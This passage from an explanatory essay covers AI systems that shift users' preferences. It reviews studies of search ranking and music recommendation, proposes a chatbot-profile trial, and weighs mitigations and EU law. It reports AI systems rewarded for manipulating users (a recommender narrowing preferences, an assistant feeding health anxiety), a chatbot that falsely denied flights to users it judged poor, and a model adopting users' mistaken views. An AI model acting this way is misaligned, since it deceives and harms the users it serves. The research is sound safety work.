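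Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power in online search without help from the search companies. Their browser extension, Powermeter, randomly rearranged the results page each time one of 85 participants searched on Google or Bing. This took about 40 milliseconds, too fast for people to notice. Over five months, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

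Google's top result received 43% of clicks when it stayed in place and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, more than half of its clicks. If fixed preferences alone had determined what people clicked on, the order would have made no difference. Google's power over clicks on its top result is therefore at least 0.27 for these participants, who were people the researchers knew or had contacted.

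Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks. A search engine that used only the clicks from one order would therefore have rated that order roughly right. The researchers had to compare the orders to see that Google's usual top result did better in first place than the other results did.

This is strong evidence that a platform can steer behaviour, but we can learn little from it about lasting preferences. The analysis depends on the assumption that rearranging one search doesn't affect how the person behaves in the next. That is reasonable for clicks, but it rules out the slow changes that matter here. A study of preferences would have to keep each person in the same condition for weeks instead of drawing a new one for every search. Hardt and colleagues also stress that a platform can have the power to steer behaviour without causing harm.

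### Listeners who play to the algorithm

Even with random assignment, a change in feedback may only mean that people have changed how they communicate with the system. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to test for this. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions.

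The researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest got no such information. In reality, the player picked songs at random for everyone.

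| What participants believed | Effect on their behaviour |
|---|---|
| The algorithm mainly watches likes and dislikes | 11.7 likes and dislikes per session on average |
| The algorithm mainly watches listening time | 6.4 likes and dislikes per session on average |
| They will get personal recommendations | 3.6 more likes and dislikes and 3.0 more quick skips than those who didn't expect any |

Nothing suggests that the groups had different tastes, since the researchers randomly chose what to tell participants and which songs to play them. A system that treated every like as a sign of enjoyment would still have inferred different tastes. One participant hated a song by the band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk.

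Likes fell when the instructions mentioned only listening time, and people who expected recommendations also skipped more. Some people may just have followed the researchers' hints, but that can't easily explain either result. However, expecting recommendations didn't make the hints about the algorithm more effective, which surprised Cen and colleagues. When asked about their usual apps, about 47% of participants described behaving strategically, but this figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the written answers and its results varied widely across ten attempts.

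Researchers can try to tell strategic behaviour from a changed preference by removing the benefit of acting strategically. This may not be enough, because someone who has spent years training Spotify may keep doing it out of habit. The experiment suggests that researchers can also change what people believe the system is tracking, which should alter strategic behaviour but not a person's tastes.

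### A test for a chatbot with user profiles

A company with a widely used assistant could follow the whole loop in one study. The proposal here tests a harmless note, "prefers detailed answers", against its opposite, "prefers brief answers". It enrols adults whose early choices don't clearly favour either kind, so that neither note is obviously false, and assigns them at random to four groups for 12 weeks:

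- The first group uses an assistant whose profile of them contains the note "prefers detailed answers".
- The second group's profile contains "prefers brief answers".
- The third group uses the same assistant without a profile.
- The fourth group agrees not to use any chat assistant, in return for a free subscription later. Some will use one anyway, so the researchers should ask about it.

Half of the people with a profile can see their note and half can't, which separates the effect of knowing a label from the effect of the answers. The company doesn't update the notes or retrain the model during the study. For another four weeks, the first three groups use the version without a profile, which now regularly offers both a short and a long answer. The fourth group continues without an assistant.

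At the start and after 6, 12 and 16 weeks, an independent team shows participants 20 new questions, each with a short and a long answer containing the same facts. Participants pick the answer they would rather receive, knowing that the company will never see their choices. The team also asks participants whether they think longer answers are more likely to be correct, because a change in that belief could change their choices even if their taste for length stayed the same.

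The main measure is how often people pick long answers. Before the study begins, the researchers commit to what would count as an induced preference shift. After 12 weeks, the "detailed" group must pick long answers at least 5 percentage points more often than the "brief" group, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. At least half of the difference must remain after 16 weeks, and changed beliefs must not account for it.

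If individual shares typically vary by about 25 points around the average, a trial with 400 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference. But each profile may account for only half of that difference, and detecting a 2.5-point difference from the group without a profile would take about 1,600 people per group. That is a large trial, though it would involve only a tiny fraction of the users of a company that has hundreds of millions.

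The last step is to run a fresh copy of the company's classifier, without access to the original notes, on the feedback from the final four weeks, when everyone with an assistant had the same version. If it labels more of the "detailed" group than of the "brief" group as "prefers detailed answers", people's feedback will have confirmed notes that the company assigned at random.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
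|---|---|
| In-app feedback differs between the two notes, but choices outside the app don't | Strategic behaviour or a response to the setting |
| Outside choices differ at 12 weeks but not at 16 | A temporary change |
| Outside choices differ at both points, but the classifier finds no difference | A preference shift that doesn't feed back into the classification |
| Outside choices differ at both points, and the classifier confirms the random notes | The full loop |
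| All three groups with an assistant differ from the group without one, but not from each other | An effect of using AI, not of being classified |

A clear negative result would also be useful if the study was precise enough to rule out a 5-point difference, but it would apply only to these notes and to 12 weeks of use. The note "anxious about health" would need its own trial, and nobody should randomly assign that note to people who are calm. The company could instead withhold it from a random half of the users who were about to receive it, and later compare how much reassurance each half wants. A doctor should monitor both halves.

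## How could the effect be limited?

A developer who found the full loop in such a trial could change what the assistant records about people, what it is rewarded for in training, or what data the next version learns from. Tests of these remedies have so far used simulated users or measured something other than lasting preferences.

### Storing less, and for less time

Assistants could store less about each user, so that they don't act on the same classification for months. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes that assistants use low-stakes preferences, such as tone and answer length, fairly freely, but need stronger consent and limits for health information, signs of vulnerability and predictions of emotional state. "Prefers detailed answers" could then stay in a profile, while "anxious about health" would need the user's agreement. Coarser profiles would also make it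 harder to single out the few users who are easiest to change. But assistants would give worse help where the detail matters, for example if they don't know that a user asking about exercise has a heart condition.

However, a model can classify people without a stored profile. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Llama 2 chatbot's internal activity contained estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. In conversations with 19 people, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. The chatbot's estimates also affected its answers. When the researchers set its estimate of a user's socioeconomic status to low, it stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and said none existed. Storing less information about users therefore limits what an assistant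 carries from one conversation to the next, but doesn't limit what it infers during a conversation.

Notes could also expire. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which memories that the assistant often uses grow stronger and neglected ones fade. This is sensible for notes about a user's diet, but it would preserve the notes that shape the most answers. To weaken the loop, a note would have to expire a fixed time after the assistant made it, however often the assistant had used it. Even then, if the user had already become more anxious, the assistant might make the same note again unless it first gave ordinary answers for a while. Nobody knows the right lifetime for a note. *Fortunate Recall* (2026), which builds decay rates into an assistant's memory, acknowledges that its rates may not suit every culture.

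Deleting a note may not remove its influence either. If a user deletes the message "I live in Paris", the assistant's earlier advice about running by the Seine still reveals the city. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) asked the model gpt-5-nano to forget one fact about each of 100 invented people while it still had the full conversation. The model still answered 98.5% of questions about those facts correctly. Ohrimenko's system records which messages the model had read when it wrote each reply. When a message is deleted, the system also deletes every reply that depended on it, which cut the share of correct answers to 2.5%. The system shows the model only the messages most relevant to each question, and this lowered the model's accuracy on one test of ordinary recall from 76% to 69%.

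For the health-anxious user, this method would delete the note and the soothing answers. But it would keep the user's later requests for reassurance, because it doesn't track how a reply affects what the user writes next.

### Recording what the assistant did

Many memory systems record mainly the user's side of a conversation. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested how this affects a model's judgment. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view, then asked GPT-5.2 a question on the same matter. On moral questions that it answered correctly without any history, the model switched to the user's answer 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole conversation, but 41.2% of the time when it had only the notes made by Mem0, a commercial memory system.

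The researchers then replaced Mem0's notes with short summaries of what both sides had said, which reduced the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%. Accuracy on a separate memory test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. Warning the model that its memories might contain misconceptions reduced the rate only to 26.5% and slightly lowered accuracy on the memory test.

A summary of this kind could record that the health-anxious user asked about a mole again after the assistant had offered to look at it the next day. A person or model later judging whether the user was anxious could then see that the assistant had prompted the request. However, the experiment measured agreement with mistakes. The summaries also had no way of reconciling old information with new, so they would probably get worse over months of use.

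Developers can also limit when a note applies. According to *PersistBench* (2026), many deployed systems give the model all its stored memories about the user at the start of each conversation. An assistant that used health notes only for health questions would at least not treat someone as anxious when they asked for a recipe.

### Showing people their profiles

Chen and colleagues gave participants a dashboard that showed the chatbot's estimates of them and let them change those estimates. Participants rated their wish to see the estimates at 6.11 out of 7 and their wish to use the controls at 6.00. Nearly half found biased answers by experimenting. One asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, set the estimate of socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day one. But six participants said the estimates could be uncomfortable to see, especially when wrong.

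*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) summarises earlier research on advertising profiles, which also found that people were often surprised by the entries and used the display to question or change them. In Kondo and colleagues' study of YouTube histories, 12 of the 14 participants reflected on whether their viewing matched their goals. One compared their viewing to eating junk food without a mirror and thought they might cut down, but the study didn't check whether they did.

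The advert experiments suggest a risk that a user who checks the note "anxious about health" in the settings will see some truth in it and become more convinced that it is accurate.

For most notes, showing the profile still seems less risky than hiding it. Displayed labels may have had only brief effects in those experiments, whereas a hidden note can shape answers for months without anyone being able to object. The case for showing them is weaker for sensitive labels, which it may be better not to store at all.

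The assistant could reduce the conflict by presenting its guess as a setting instead of a label. A user can change "Answers about symptoms: long, with reassurance" without deciding what kind of person they are. The assistant could also ask what the user prefers before revealing its guess, since people who saw a predicted rating before rating a film moved their own ratings towards it. Neither idea has been tested in a trial, but the trial proposed in the previous section could test the first by showing some participants a label and others a setting.

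Hiding the label is easier to justify for predicted ratings. A film site can leave its prediction off the page where people enter their own rating. The site loses little, because they have already chosen and watched the film. Some will still remember a prediction they saw earlier.

### Penalising the preference shift

If training still rewards a system for changing people, the system may find ways to do it without a profile. Two years before the comparison of eight objectives, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed changing the reward itself. Their method has three parts:

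1. Learn how preferences change. A neural network studies which lists of items past recommenders showed people and what they picked. It learns to estimate each person's next preferences. Nobody can observe these directly, so the researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices and train the network until its predicted choices match the real ones.
2. Simulate the new recommender before deploying it. The recommender offers a list, the network predicts the person's choice, and that choice joins the person's history. Repeating this many times produces a forecast of how the person's preferences would develop.
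3. Score each chosen item by three sets of preferences instead of one.

If x is the item and r(x; u) is its value to someone with preferences u, the score at each step is

r(x; u_now) + r(x; u_start) + r(x; u_natural)

Here u_now is what the person wants under the new recommender, u_start is what they wanted at the beginning, and u_natural is what they would have come to want if a recommender had picked items at random. An item that appeals to the person only after the new recommender has changed their preferences scores high on the first term but low on the other two, which acts as a penalty.

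The researchers tested the method on simulated users. They designed users with certain preferences to choose more predictably than others, so that a recommender could gain by moving users towards those preferences. The table gives average totals over a simulated session.

| Preferences used for scoring | Recommender that plans one step ahead | Recommender that plans long-term | Long-term recommender with penalty |
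|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender moved users' preferences into one small region and got the most engagement. Judged by users' starting preferences, however, their choices had slightly negative value. The penalty kept users much closer to their starting and natural preferences, but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised recommender's higher sum is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers trained it to maximise that sum. The smaller change in users' preferences is better evidence that the method worked.

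For these results, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real developer would have to train on the network's forecasts, and the penalised recommender did nearly as well that way, with a true sum of 15.52. But the network overestimated the sum for the recommender without a penalty, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly, so they could help a developer choose between systems, but they could be badly misleading about whether a system is safe enough to release.

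The baseline is also imperfect because a random recommender still influences people. A chat assistant has no obvious equivalent, since random answers to a question about a headache would be useless. The penalty discourages any change that the developer hasn't listed as safe, so an assistant trained this way might never have helped Ruth.

Kanwal and Tran propose fixed limits, which high engagement could not outweigh. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between people's expected preferences with the system and under a chosen baseline. The system must then satisfy

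Δ(t) < δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Kanwal and Tran intend the first limit to control the speed of change, but as written it only caps the distance from the baseline, so preferences could jump almost that far in a single step. The limits also compare averages, so if a developer applied them to all users together, a system could push half the users one way and half the other without exceeding either. Kanwal and Tran leave the values of δ and B open and haven't tested the proposal.

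*Long-term Measurements* (2026) similarly suggests tracking language models' effects on users, such as loss of skill, over long periods and using the measurements as constraints or rewards. Constraints look safer than rewards if the measures depend on users' own judgments, because rewarding later satisfaction gave the AI an incentive to convert Bob.

### Removing the reward for the shift

A developer can also stop crediting the system for changed preferences without penalising the change. When an assistant answers a question about a symptom, the answer can lead to good ratings by two routes:

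- answer → the user finds it useful → good rating
- answer → the user becomes more anxious → the user wants more reassurance → good ratings for later soothing answers

Training over a long enough period rewards a system both for satisfying a user's preferences and for changing them to be easier to satisfy. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes objectives that reward only the first. The developer scores each action as if the user's preferences had developed the way they would have after a default action, so making the user more anxious adds nothing to the score. Shortening the planning horizon can have a similar but cruder effect, and it can favour clickbait.

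Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the short way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective is scored as if the person stayed put, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way.

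The same would happen with Bob. Conspiracy theories score badly under his original preferences, so a system trained this way would not convert him to them. But if a friend had already converted him, the system would keep showing him more conspiracy theories.

This is also why removing the incentive doesn't stop accidental change. The method removes the second route from the score, but a soothing answer can still make the user more anxious. The assistant gets neither credit nor a penalty for this, so if soothing answers earn good ratings by the first route, it will keep giving them and then adapt to the more anxious user.

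Farquhar and colleagues observed this kind of drift when they tested the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues built. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But the drift continued, because simulated users grew more interested in whatever the site showed them. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The researchers conclude that their method makes a system safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Health anxiety may well not be stable in this sense.

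The method also depends on a forecast of what people would otherwise have wanted. The developer can't get a forecast over several steps from experiments alone, and so has to rely on a simulation and its assumptions, as with the penalty.

### Weakening the effect of retraining

Even if the reward ignores future preferences, repeated retraining can turn a small change into a large one. We can compare three ways to limit this growth using the streaming example, in which publishing a share θ makes the true share 0.3 + 0.5θ.

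| Change | Published share in the end | True share among viewers who see it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Halve people's response to the figure | 40% | 40% |
| Retrain half as often | 60%, but later | 60% |
| Take half of the training data from viewers who see no figure | 40% | 50% |
| Take all of the training data from viewers who see no figure | 30% | 45% |

Halving the response works best here because it weakens the effect in every round. The service could do this by making the figure less prominent. An assistant could let the profile affect only some answers, or affect all of them less, but its answers would then suit people less well.

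In the theory of Perdomo and colleagues, a developer who keeps a personalised model within a distance d of an unpersonalised one limits the difference in people's data to εd, where ε measures how strongly people respond to a change in the model. But the developer has to know ε, and a small daily effect could accumulate and exceed the bound, because the theory assumes that people have no memory.

Retraining less often does not bound the final result in this way. It gives the developer more time to notice a problem, but it also gives people more time to adapt between rounds. In the example of long and short answers, which is based on the model of Wei and colleagues, letting people adapt fully before the next retraining would raise the share of long answers from 60% to 62.4%, instead of to 61.2%.

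Feedback from people without profiles protects the training target more than it protects the other users. A service that learned only from viewers who saw no figure would still change everyone else's taste, and its prediction would be 15 points too low for them. Wei and colleagues prove that enough outside data leads to a single stable outcome, but their proof requires a very strict condition and assumes that these data stay fixed. Feedback from people without profiles stays fixed only if their preferences don't change, which is doubtful if they use the same assistant or talk to people who do.

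### What European law covers

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if this distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm.

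Neither ban requires the company to intend the harm, and the Act's preamble mentions harms that build up over time. The bans could therefore cover gradual, unintended changes in preferences. But they probably don't cover most such changes, because a reassuring answer is hard to call a manipulative technique and a new taste for long answers is not a significant harm. The health-anxious user would have a stronger case if the assistant had deceived them or exploited a serious anxiety disorder.

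The Digital Services Act covers profiling more directly. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. The first companies have had to comply since August 2023. This duty applies whether or not the profiling harms anyone, but companies may keep the profiled version as the default. It also covers only recommender systems on these services, so it may not apply to how a chat assistant words its answers.

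A feed without profiling can still change what people want, and the experiment on X suggests that switching to one may not undo earlier changes.

The Digital Services Act also requires these companies to assess each year whether their services pose systemic risks, including serious harm to users' mental well-being, and to reduce the risks they find. Gradual, unintended change can fall under this duty if it is harmful enough, because the duty doesn't depend on a manipulative technique. But a company that measures only clicks and ratings could easily miss such change.
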